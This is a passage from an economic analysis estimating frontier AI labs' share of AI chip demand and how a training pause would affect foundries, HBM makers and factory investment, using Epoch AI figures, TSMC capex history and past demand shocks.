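The 40 per cent in that example was invented, but it is close to the best available estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing the five frontier labs were using for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains the method and adds rougher estimates for the end of 2024. The unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the peak 8-bit speed of one Nvidia H100 chip.

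| Lab | End of 2024 (millions) | End of 2025 (millions) | 90% interval for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |
| Sum of the medians | 1.47 | 6.13 | |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) produced the intervals by drawing many random values for each uncertain input and keeping the middle 90 per cent of the results. The inputs vary a lot in quality. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into chips using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. SpaceXAI's figure is also fairly firm,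 because its parent company has disclosed how many chips its main data centres hold.

The figure for Anthropic depends on a memo in which its rival OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of compute, as taekim described in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI had a motive to understate that number. But Epoch AI estimates that a single Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to serve Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic also rents chips elsewhere, so a total above one million is plausible.

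The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the weakest. Epoch AI estimated how many working chips each parent company had, then judged what share went to its lab. It estimated about 46 per cent at Google and 52 per cent at Meta, but it thinks the true share could be anywhere from a third to two-thirds at Google and could exceed two-thirds at Meta.

### From five estimates to one share

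If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the labs' total is probably between about 5 and 7.5 million. The world total is harder to determine. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* put total AI chip sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. But chip companies usually record a sale when they deliver the hardware, and the chips may still need to be built into servers and installed in a data centre.

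If chips start running three months after they are sold, those running at the end of December were the ones sold by the end of September, about 16 million. If the delay is six months, about 12 million were running. The labs' 6.1 million chips are 31 per cent of all those sold, 38 per cent of those running after a three-month delay and 51 per cent of those running after a six-month delay. The length of the delay makes such a difference because sales were growing so fast that, on these figures, companies sold two-fifths of the total in the second half of 2025.

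That range is too wide because the installation delay also affects the labs' total. Epoch AI's figures for Google DeepMind and Meta already assume that chips typically take about three months to install. If they took six, both companies would have had fewer working chips, the labs' total would fall to about 5.6 million, and the labs' share would be 47 per cent instead of 51. With no delay, the total would rise to 7.1 million and the share would be 36 per cent instead of 31. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. The most likely share is therefore a little under 40 per cent.

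The labs' share could change by a few percentage points depending on what is counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that Epoch AI probably leaves out of OpenAI's figure, and including them could add up to 3 points. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only the main chip designers and begins in 2022 at the earliest, so the world total is slightly too low and the labs' share slightly too high.

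### Owners, users and buyers

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic owned almost none. Counting only the chips these two labs own would understate their share of demand, but attributing all of the five companies' chips to them would overstate it.

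Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing, but about half of Google's AI computing served its cloud division in 2025. That half included computing for companies using Google's Gemini models, which counts towards DeepMind's demand, as well as chips that Google rented to Anthropic and to businesses with no connection to a frontier lab. Ownership may become a better guide to demand from frontier labs, since Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres, as Forlini reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

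The formula for a pause's effect uses the labs' share of new purchases, which differs from their share of the chips already running. In 2025 the five labs' use grew by about 4.7 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock roughly tripled, so if it was 16 million at the end of the year, it had grown by about 10.7 million. The labs therefore accounted for about 44 per cent of the growth, compared with 38 per cent of the stock. OpenAI's use grew by 1.36 million, or 13 per cent of the world's growth. Its share would be 10 per cent measured against chips sold, and 17 per cent with a six-month delay.

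The 44 per cent figure is less certain than the 38 per cent figure because it also depends on estimates for 2024. Epoch AI describes its estimate of DeepMind's share of Google's computing that year as "a fairly unprincipled guess". If DeepMind started 2025 at the top of Epoch AI's interval, the five labs' share of the growth would be 40 per cent.

Nvidia's annual report offers a weak check on the figure for OpenAI. Nvidia said that a meaningful amount of its revenue came from one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Companies often disclose customers that account for more than 10 per cent of revenue, but Nvidia did not say whether this one passed that threshold.

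Labs can also use more chips without anyone buying new ones. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 280,000 H100-equivalents that SpaceXAI had been using. Growth in the labs' use therefore only approximates new purchases. The labs also account for a much smaller share of a foundry's business than of AI chips if the foundry makes phone processors as well.

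### When only training stops

In 2025, OpenAI split its computing about equally between inference and R&D, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share had gone to R&D. Anthropic's split moved the other way, so the two labs don't show a consistent shift towards serving customers as labs grow.

Anthropic's S-1, the filing for its public share sale, shows that it spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At most 27 per cent of that went on serving customers, down from at most 44 per cent a year earlier, even though revenue had risen 14-fold. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66 per cent went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The AI Corner quotes an analyst who puts the labs' usual split at 60 per cent training and 40 per cent inference. He expects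 training's share to grow, though he says most people disagree.

A pause on the largest training runs would affect only part of the research budget. Most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of all its computing. The next table applies these splits to all five labs, which is a simplification because three of them have not disclosed theirs.

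| What the pause stops | Part of the labs' computing | Share of all new AI chips in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the labs do | All | 44% |
| Training and research, at Anthropic's 2026 split | About two-thirds | 29% |
| Training and research, at OpenAI's 2025 split | About half | 22% |
| Final training runs only | Less than a quarter | Less than 11% |

A pause that stops only the final runs therefore directly affects at most a quarter as much demand as one that shuts the labs down. Some experiments would probably stop too, since they prepare for large runs, but a lab might instead move the freed chips to other research.

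The table probably understates how far the labs' orders would fall in the first year, because a lab could serve new customers with the chips it had used for training. If a lab divided its computing as OpenAI did in 2025, stopping all training and research would let it double its service to customers without buying more chips. With Anthropic's division, it could serve about three times as much demand. Anthropic says its customers want more computing than it can supply, so it would use some of the freed chips immediately. But its new orders could still fall to almost nothing for a year or more, unless it had already signed contracts for more chips.

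### The other buyers

Assuming the three-month delay, users outside the five labs were running almost 10 million H100-equivalents in total at the end of 2025. Meta's recommender systems account for perhaps 0.8 million of these. Meta has its own reasons to buy more, because it credits AI recommendations with much of a 30 per cent rise in the time people spend on Instagram videos. Google's advertising business is similar in size to Meta's, but Google hasn't disclosed how much computing its recommenders use.

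Ordinary cloud customers are another large group, and some of them have been waiting for chips. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said when presenting results for the last quarter of 2025 that the company's cloud business could have grown faster with more capacity. The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI* reports that Microsoft was rationing its GPUs, with its own products first, its research teams second, and outside customers last. Other buyers include smaller AI developers and companies running open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI thinks demand for these models may be surging but gives no figure.

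China had just over 5 per cent of the AI computing sold by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, so this share is a poor measure of what they would buy without the controls. If the United States relaxed them, Chinese companies might buy a large share of the chips that now go to the labs, but a government that had just paused its own labs on safety grounds would have an obvious reason to keep the controls.

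Suppose a pause removed 22 per cent of new purchases, as in the table's third row. Buyers outside the labs account for about 56 per cent of purchases, so they would have to buy about 40 per cent more than planned to make up the difference. If the labs stopped buying altogether, the other buyers would have to buy almost 80 per cent more. Their computing grew about 2.6-fold in 2025, but the extra purchases would have to come on top of the growth the chip industry already expects.

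Rental prices show some unmet demand, though less than their rise in early 2026 might suggest. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30 per cent, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause. Customers who gave up when the price rose might well return if it fell, but r excludes them because it counts only customers willing to pay the current price, such as those Microsoft was rationing. There is good evidence that r was above zero in early 2026, but very little on how far above, because Microsoft hasn't disclosed how long its queue is.

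### Budgets and backlogs

The labs' share has probably grown since the end of 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Because chips are also improving, its capacity should more than triple. Anthropic reportedly planned to spend about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025.

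The industry as a whole is growing more slowly. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capital spending at the largest cloud companies is on course to reach $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

In a deliberately simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI computing and quadruple their use each year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. While their share is small, the two labs can expand by renting chips that would otherwise have gone to other customers. Once they use most of the chips, they can keep up that pace only if factories produce more, and if they paused, there would be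 fewer other customers to replace their demand.

Epoch AI reported in November that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Those third-quarter shipments equal about half of all the TPU capacity Google owned at the end of 2025. Anthropic has agreed to pay Broadcom about $161 billion to rent TPU equipment, some of which came into use in 2026, so part of the increase may reflect Anthropic's demand rather than Google's.

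Contracts for later years depend even more on these two labs. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the largest cloud companies' backlog, the revenue customers have contracted to pay them in future, was $2.34 trillion in mid-2026, almost three times the figure a year earlier. According to Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*, Jefferies estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for 45 to 50 per cent of the backlog at Amazon, 40 per cent at Google and 30 to 40 per cent at Microsoft. A report by The Information, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years*, also attributed about half of a $2 trillion backlog at four companies to the two labs.

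The two labs' share of current cloud revenue varies widely by provider. In the second quarter of 2026 it was roughly 6 per cent at Amazon, 25 per cent at Microsoft and 45 per cent at Google. Cloud revenue includes ordinary storage and computing, so the labs' share of revenue from AI chips must be higher.

Backlogs, by contrast, overstate the labs' share of demand, because a lab signs for five or ten years while many smaller customers pay by the hour and hardly appear in a backlog. *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), a tally by the investor blog AIStockWire, has the same problem. It counts signed contracts for AI computing at face value, including maximum amounts that the customer may never spend. It also leaves out chips that Google or Meta buys for its own data centres, which don't require such a contract. The 89 per cent in the title is therefore far above the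 two labs' share of chip demand. The contracts still matter to a company deciding whether to build capacity for 2029, because they are among the few firm promises it has.

How binding the labs' spending commitments are depends on the contract terms. Reuters reported from a confidential version of Anthropic's S-1 that the company planned to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) adds that about 80 per cent of this either could not be cancelled or had to be paid whether or not Anthropic used the computing. After Anthropic filed the S-1 publicly in October 2026, Tom's Hardware added up the deals in it and got about $800 billion, though some of the figures were estimates or upper limits. After an amended filing in November, AIStockWire classed $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable.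 It found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

A lab with contracts of this kind would keep paying for new data centres during a pause, at least for a while, so the cloud company would have less reason to cancel its chip orders. But some large deals are easier to leave. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to withdraw on 90 days' notice once its initial periods end in January and March 2027.

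A contract also protects a cloud company only while the lab can pay. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered, compared with revenue of about $46 billion a year at its mid-2026 pace. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. A pause that discouraged those customers or Anthropic's investors could therefore make it harder for Anthropic to pay, even under contracts that look unbreakable.

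### Buyers who followed the labs

The labs' share of chip purchases may understate their influence on demand. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled in 2023, but OpenAI was using only about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Many of the chips went to companies that had seen what OpenAI's model could do and wanted something similar, or feared what a competitor might do with it. Google's leaders thought products such as ChatGPT threatened the survival of its search business. If the labs influence other companies' purchases in this way, a pause would reduce orders from many companies it didn't cover.

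The history supports the claim that labs started the boom, but that doesn't mean they sustain it. A bank that learned from ChatGPT that language models can answer customers' questions would still know this during a pause. Its demand for chips would fall only if it had been buying them in advance for better models it expected soon, or to keep up with competitors that had better models. Meta's spending on recommenders would be even less affected by a pause, because Meta can measure what those systems earn this year.

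This kind of influence makes r smaller and could make it negative. If a pause directly removed 22 per cent of new purchases and the buyers outside the labs responded by cutting their orders by a tenth, the total loss would be about 28 per cent, and r would be about −0.25. If those buyers ordered more instead, r would be positive.

Share prices hint that investors see a connection between frontier labs and demand for AI chips. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, well below the $70 billion that had been circulating. According to *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), shares fell that day by 8 per cent at CoreWeave, 6 per cent at Oracle and Intel, 5 per cent at AMD and Broadcom, and 3 per cent at Nvidia. But the gap between the revenue figures came largely from different accounting definitions, and one day's share prices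 don't measure chip orders. Several of these companies also sell to OpenAI, directly or through a cloud provider, so the falls could reflect OpenAI's own spending, its influence on other buyers, or both.

Chip orders from companies that neither sell computing to the labs nor build products on their models would be better evidence. If those companies ordered more after an impressive new model and less after a disappointing one, the labs' influence on demand would extend well beyond their own purchases. If the orders instead followed the companies' revenue from advertising, robotics or other products, the labs' direct share of chip demand would be a reasonable measure of how much demand a pause would put at risk.

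## How chip output and capacity respond to demand

When orders for AI chips fall, the effect on chip production and factory building depends on the elasticity, e, which has no single value. How long each step takes and how chip companies behaved in earlier booms and busts roughly indicate where e is high and where it is low.

### From a wafer to a new factory

Epoch AI estimates that a foundry makes an accelerator's processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before. A designer can therefore change its output within a few months if factories have spare capacity. Adding capacity takes longer. ASML's lithography machines and similar equipment take 12 to 18 months to arrive, according to Epoch AI, most of the two years needed for a major factory upgrade. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including permits.

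TSMC can be quicker on a site where it already operates. In October 2026 it decided to build another N3 factory in Tainan, and the transcript by 张 puts volume production in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Even after a building is finished, TSMC has to install the tools and get them working before it can produce chips in volume. On TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in January, chief executive C.C. Wei said construction of the second Arizona factory was complete, but TSMC doesn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027, about a year and a half later.

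A company can still change its plans for a factory after starting construction and before installing the equipment. When TSMC started building its second factory in Japan, it left the technology and timetable open until it knew what customers wanted. By July it had chosen N3. If a pause had begun between the start of construction and that choice, the building might have stood empty until TSMC found another use for it.

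Packaging expands faster than chipmaking. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, based on industry reports, puts TSMC's capacity for the type of packaging used in AI accelerators at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, almost five times as much. Taiwan News reports that ASE, its subsidiary Siliconware and Amkor are also taking packaging orders that TSMC has no room for.

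Converting a production line, as TSMC is doing from N5 to N3, avoids much of the wait for new tools. It increases the supply of the scarcer wafers but reduces the supply of the others. Customers can't switch nodes as easily. Wei said in January that a company needs two or three years to prepare a complex product for an advanced technology, and then one or two more to reach high volume. If the labs gave up N3 wafers, only buyers that already had N3 designs could use them in the first years of a pause.

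Lithography is the slowest part to expand because ASML has to expand its capacity first. In July an analyst on TSMC's call mentioned that ASML had just announced an expansion for 2028. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, said then that he foresaw no bottleneck in TSMC's plans because the company works with toolmakers well in advance. By October he described tool supply as tight but kept the plans unchanged.

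### TSMC's spending since 2021

TSMC's capex shows how a foundry has responded to the AI boom so far.

| Year | Capex, billions of dollars | Earlier plan for the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 30 | |
| 2022 | about 36 | 40–44 |
| 2023 | about 30 | |
| 2024 | 29.8 | |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 38–42 |
| 2026 | 60–64 (planned) | 52–56 |

TSMC's *2021 Business Overview* gives the 2021 figure, and Evertiq's *TSMC earmarks $40+ billion for manufacturing expansion* gives the original plan for 2022. The 2022 and 2023 figures follow by subtraction from multi-year totals that TSMC gave in January 2026. They roughly match the $35.2 billion and $31.0 billion in Finboard's *TAIWAN SEMICONDUCTOR MANUFACTURING CO LTD (TSM) Cash flow*, which uses its own currency conversion.

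Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than tripled in its financial year to January 2024, yet TSMC cut its capital spending by about a sixth in 2023 and did not raise it in 2024. Demand for phones and PCs had weakened, and AI chips were still too small a part of TSMC's business to make up for it. TSMC responded to AI demand in 2025, when it raised capital spending by 37 per cent, and the midpoint of its 2026 plan would raise it by a further 52 per cent. It had reacted much faster to the earlier slump, spending at least $4 billion less in 2022 than it had planned that January.

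TSMC's capex was 33 per cent of its revenue in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2025, and will be about 35 per cent in 2026 on the current plan and sales forecast. From 2024 to 2026, revenue will have almost doubled and capex will have slightly more than doubled, which suggests that the elasticity of factory spending with respect to revenue is about one. But TSMC also sells more because it has built more, so this doesn't prove that sales alone determine spending.

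Capacity has a lower elasticity than spending because each dollar now buys less capacity. TSMC says the equipment and buildings needed to make a given number of wafers cost substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost more again for A14. Counting factories avoids this problem but ignores their size. A TSMC executive quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to spend $42 billion on expansion in 2025* said the company built an average of three factories a year from 2017 to 2020 and five a year from 2021 to 2024, and planned nine for 2025.

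TSMC's exception for N3 is a bigger change in behaviour than the budget alone suggests. Its usual limit on a node's capacity reduced the risk that tools would sit idle when phone makers moved to the next node. TSMC now plans new N3 production in Tainan and Arizona in 2027, and in Tainan and Japan in 2028, when it also expects to start volume production of a node two generations newer. It must believe that enough customers will still want N3 by then.

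Analysts expect the spending to continue. 张 reports 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, compared with an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. JPMorgan also expects $90 billion in 2027, then $109 billion in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. The bank thinks TSMC will add capacity at two to three times its historical rate. These forecasts depend on the boom lasting. TSMC could easily postpone some of the spending, because it has given no firm timetable for the total of $265 billion it has promised to invest in Arizona.

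### How much of TSMC's business is at risk

Tom's Hardware reports that high-performance computing rose from 46 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the first quarter of 2024 to 61 per cent two years later. The share reached 68 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. But the category is broad, and its share of revenue greatly overstates how much TSMC depends on the labs. In 2025, high-performance computing accounted for 58 per cent of revenue, while AI accelerators accounted for only a "high-teens" percentage.

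If accelerators were 18 per cent of TSMC's revenue and the labs accounted for 44 per cent of new AI chips in 2025, as estimated earlier from Epoch AI's figures, the labs' accelerators brought in about 8 per cent of TSMC's revenue. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the labs also need processors and networking chips.

The labs matter far more to TSMC's growth than to its current sales. In January TSMC forecast that accelerator revenue would grow at an annual rate in the mid-to-high 50s per cent from 2024 to 2029, and total revenue at about 25 per cent. At those rates, accelerators would provide about 60 per cent of the revenue TSMC added in the four years after 2025. If the labs' share of accelerators stayed at 44 per cent, the labs would account for more than a quarter of that added revenue. TSMC builds new factories to meet growth in demand, so its building plans are much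 more exposed to a pause than its current sales are.

### Packaging and memory against advanced logic

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of advanced packaging, HBM and advanced logic wafers (on which foundries make the processors) Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used for their AI chips in 2025. If the labs bought 44 per cent of new AI chips and then stopped buying them entirely, demand for each component would fall as follows, before any other buyers stepped in.

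| Component | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Fall in demand if the labs bought nothing | Fall if the labs halved their purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | Over 90% | About 40% | About 20% |
| HBM | Over 90% | About 40% | About 20% |
| Advanced logic wafers | About 12% | About 5% | Less than 3% |

A 3 per cent fall in orders for advanced wafers might barely affect a foundry, whereas a 20 per cent fall in HBM orders could stop a memory maker from building its next line. The table assumes that the labs' chips need the same mix of components as everyone else's. It also depends on estimates that vary. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four designers' share of packaging at only 80 to 85 per cent after TSMC's expansion in 2025. With that share, the 40 per cent fall becomes about 36 per cent.

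Logic wafers will become harder for AI chip designers to get. The next accelerators, such as Nvidia's Rubin, move to 3-nanometre nodes, and Epoch AI expects AI to use a larger share of advanced capacity. In 2025, AI used little of that capacity, so AI chip designers could outbid phone makers for wafers instead of waiting for a new factory. As AI becomes the main use of advanced capacity, there will be fewer wafers to win from other buyers.

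In 2025, packaging capacity and the dollar value of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market almost doubled. Epoch AI estimates that output of advanced logic wafers rose by about half. Because the HBM figure is in dollars, it overstates the growth in memory volume if prices rose.

### The memory cycle

Memory makers have long invested heavily in booms and cut back in slumps. When the pandemic boom in PCs and phones ended in 2022, memory prices collapsed. SK Hynix and Micron announced deep cuts to their 2023 investment, and Samsung, which held out longest, cut production in spring 2023. These cuts came within months of the release of ChatGPT, just before AI companies began to need far more HBM. Memory factories take years to build, so the cuts probably made the later shortage worse, though it is hard to say by how much.

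Government policy caused another fall in demand, so this case is a closer parallel to a pause. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in late 2024, ahead of new American export controls. Samsung shipped them about $1.4 billion worth in December, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that buyers other than the four American designers took about 38 per cent of supply that quarter. The controls then closed off most of the Chinese market. Epoch AI estimates that the worldwide HBM market fell from $7.5 billion in the fourth quarter to $6.5 billion in the first quarter of 2025, then rose to $7.9 billion in the second.

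American companies had replaced the lost Chinese demand within about six months. This supports the view that other buyers can step in, but it is weak evidence about a pause on frontier labs. The American designers were already increasing their orders rapidly, partly to supply those labs, so a pause would remove some of the buyers who filled the gap in 2025. Chinese buyers had also made some purchases early, so a drop was likely anyway. Epoch AI warns that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones.

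High-bandwidth memory (HBM) soon became the scarcest component. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52 per cent in early 2024 to 63 per cent at the end of 2025. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix for memory to supply Stargate, its data-centre programme. These letters are not purchase orders, so they are better evidence of what OpenAI hoped to buy than of factories being built because of its demand.

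By May 2026 all three HBM makers had effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and even for its lithography machines. Phone and PC makers also suffered, since HBM competes with ordinary memory for factory space. Wei said in January that he expected unit sales of phones and PCs to hardly grow because memory had become so expensive.

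This competition for space would soften a pause's effect on memory factories. If orders for HBM fell, the makers could return some wafers to the ordinary memory that phone and PC companies want, but the equipment that stacks HBM would be harder to reuse. Memory prices would also fall, and events in 2022 and 2023 suggest the makers would then cut investment quickly, even if their existing factories stayed busy.

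### When cryptocurrency miners stopped buying

Nvidia has twice lost a large group of customers at short notice. Miners of cryptocurrencies such as Ethereum bought great numbers of gaming cards to earn new coins when coin prices were high, but stopped buying when prices collapsed in 2018. Retailers and distributors were left with unsold mid-range cards, and Nvidia held back new shipments until they had cleared their stock. It still released a new generation of gaming cards that autumn.

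Mining collapsed again in 2022. Coin prices fell, and in September Ethereum switched to a method that didn't need GPUs. Nvidia cut shipments to distributors, helped retailers lower prices and wrote down its inventory. It released its next generation of GPUs in October. On both occasions, output responded within months, while chips already in development still launched.

TSMC's capex rose by about half in 2019, after the first bust, but fell by about an eighth in 2023, after the second, according to Finboard. Demand from miners probably explains little of either change, because miners were a small part of TSMC's business and the second bust coincided with the slump in phones and PCs.

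Miners also sold their old cards, which competed with new ones. Labs might have a similar effect if they stopped training and their cloud providers rented the freed chips to other customers. But the parallel is limited, because Nvidia could still sell the same cards to gamers, while a pause would affect larger customers who buy more specialised equipment.

Even Nvidia's investors struggled to see how much of the boom in its gaming sales came from cryptocurrency miners. In 2022 the company paid a penalty to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had failed to disclose how important mining had been to its earlier growth. The effect of the labs' demand is hard to estimate for the same reason when it is unclear from a sale to a cloud company who will use the chip.

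### What a shortage shows

Both sides can claim that the shortage supports them. A critic of the demand model can say that chipmakers are already working at their limit, so losing some customers would change nothing. A supporter can answer that chipmakers reached that limit because they had not expected so much demand, and that they would build less capacity if they expected less. A dominant seller may also be keeping chips scarce to charge more for them.

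If caution explains the shortage, chip companies should have been able to build more but chosen not to. TSMC had the money. By Finboard's figures, its capex was about 76 per cent of its operating cash flow in 2023, but only 52 per cent in 2024 and 56 per cent in 2025. Its capex was also lower in 2024 than in 2022, so toolmakers could probably have sold it more equipment. Wei's comments fit this explanation. Asked in January whether demand for AI was real, he said he was "also very nervous about it" and that careless investment would be a disaster for TSMC.

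However, TSMC's low spending in 2024 is weaker evidence of caution than it looks. The shortage that year was in packaging, which takes a small part of TSMC's budget, and TSMC more than doubled its packaging capacity during the year. The memory industry provides better evidence, because customers offered SK Hynix money for new lines. They would have had little reason to do so if it were already building as fast as engineers and toolmakers allowed. The offers suggest that SK Hynix was reluctant to bear the risk alone.

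A sign of physical limits would be companies that have decided to build but can't go any faster, and TSMC is in that position in 2026. It is bringing forward its factory schedules, converting old lines and getting more wafers from existing ones, yet in January it did not expect supply and demand to be better balanced until 2028 or 2029 (Taipei Times, 2026). Cloud companies told Wei that they had planned their power supply five or six years ahead and that TSMC's chips were now the bottleneck. In July he said packaging was so tight that it "limits my customers' growth", even after years of rapid expansion.

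TSMC's market share and profits are evidence that it is a dominant seller. It has about 90 per cent of the world's advanced manufacturing capacity, and its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from about 60 per cent in 2025 to 66 per cent in the third quarter of 2026. But a seller that restricts supply to raise its price normally raises it until everyone still willing to pay can be served, so TSMC's long queue suggests that its price is below what customers would pay. Wei said he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it.

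TSMC has also welcomed packaging technology from competitors. This is only limited evidence against the claim that it is deliberately keeping supply scarce, because most of its revenue comes from wafers and it sells more of them when other companies can package them. Its own expansion and the risk of losing customers are stronger evidence. JPMorgan says some customers have begun to consider Intel and Samsung as alternatives.

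Nvidia doesn't appear to be restricting chip output either. Its share of the world's HBM rose from about 45 per cent in early 2024 to over 75 per cent at the end of 2025. Buying that much memory would be unnecessarily expensive if Nvidia wanted to make fewer chips, although it may have kept memory from competitors. Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods in January 2026, but these probably included many of the roughly 700,000 H200 chips that, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI, it likely meant to sell in China once exports were approved.

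Deliberate scarcity is harder to rule out for memory. Only three companies make HBM, and Wei mentioned a memory maker with a gross margin of 86 per cent. A genuine shortage would produce the same margin, so the margin alone doesn't show that the scarcity is deliberate. There would be much stronger reason to suspect it if the three companies refused customers' offers to pay for new production lines while tools and sites were available.

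TSMC's shortage of capacity is most plausibly due to both past caution and slow construction. The company built too little in earlier years to meet the boom, and new factories take too long to build for it to catch up before about 2028. The critic is therefore right that supply limits current output, and that a modest loss of demand would not reduce it. The supporter is right about the longer term, because capacity in 2029 depends on how much demand companies expect today.

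### Losing 20 orders or 40

We can extend the earlier queue example to the next factory, using invented numbers. Suppose a foundry can make 100 batches of chips a year, has orders for 130, and is deciding how much capacity to open in two years. It expects orders to grow by 20 per cent a year but builds for only four-fifths of that forecast because it suspects that customers are exaggerating.

| Orders lost in the pause | Orders left | Output this year | New capacity planned |
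|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 110 | 100 | 27 |
| 40 | 90 | 90 | 4 |

Losing 20 orders leaves this year's output unchanged, because customers in the queue take the free places. The foundry does not need to lower its list price, but companies that were paying extra to get chips sooner will pay less. Cloud rental prices may fall too. But the planned expansion shrinks by almost half, so capacity in two years will be 127 instead of 150. That is 15 per cent lower, about the same as the percentage of orders lost.

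Losing 40 orders empties the queue and leaves a tenth of the factory idle. The foundry can accept an output of 90, or cut its prices until other buyers fill the remaining capacity. Even if lower prices keep the factory full, the foundry has almost no reason to invest in expansion, because its customers would be paying less.

When 20 orders disappear in this example, the elasticity rises from zero in the first year to about one by the third, but that follows from the planner's simple rule. A real foundry might keep building to stop a competitor from taking its customers, or because it expected the pause to end before the new factory opened. It could also cut back more than it would under the rule. If the labs had been the main source of growth, the foundry might lower its growth forecast as well as its starting point. With 110 orders growing by 10 per cent a year instead of 20 per cent, it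 would add only about 6 batches of capacity, and its tool orders for expansion would fall by almost 90 per cent.

Toolmakers would not necessarily lose that much business at once, because other customers are waiting for tools. Intel, Samsung and the memory makers could take some of the delivery slots that TSMC gave up, but they would be less willing to if they expected the pause to reduce demand for their own chips too.

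## Whether chip technology improves faster when demand rises

Factory spending follows expected sales fairly closely. Companies can buy factories, but better chips depend on engineers finding out how to make them, which extra money doesn't guarantee. Economists have argued since the 1950s about how much demand determines what people invent, mostly using evidence from other industries.

### Does invention follow the market?

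The economist Jacob Schmookler made the best-known argument that demand drives invention. He thought the ability to invent was widespread and flexible, so inventors would turn to whichever problems paid best, and larger markets would attract more inventions. To test this, he sorted American machinery patents by the industry that would use the machines, then compared the counts with each industry's investment in new equipment. According to Scherer's *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention* (1982), Schmookler studied up to 23 industries over various periods between 1936 and 1950. Differences in investment accounted for 85 to 92 per cent of the variation in patents, and an industry that invested twice as much had about twice as many patents.

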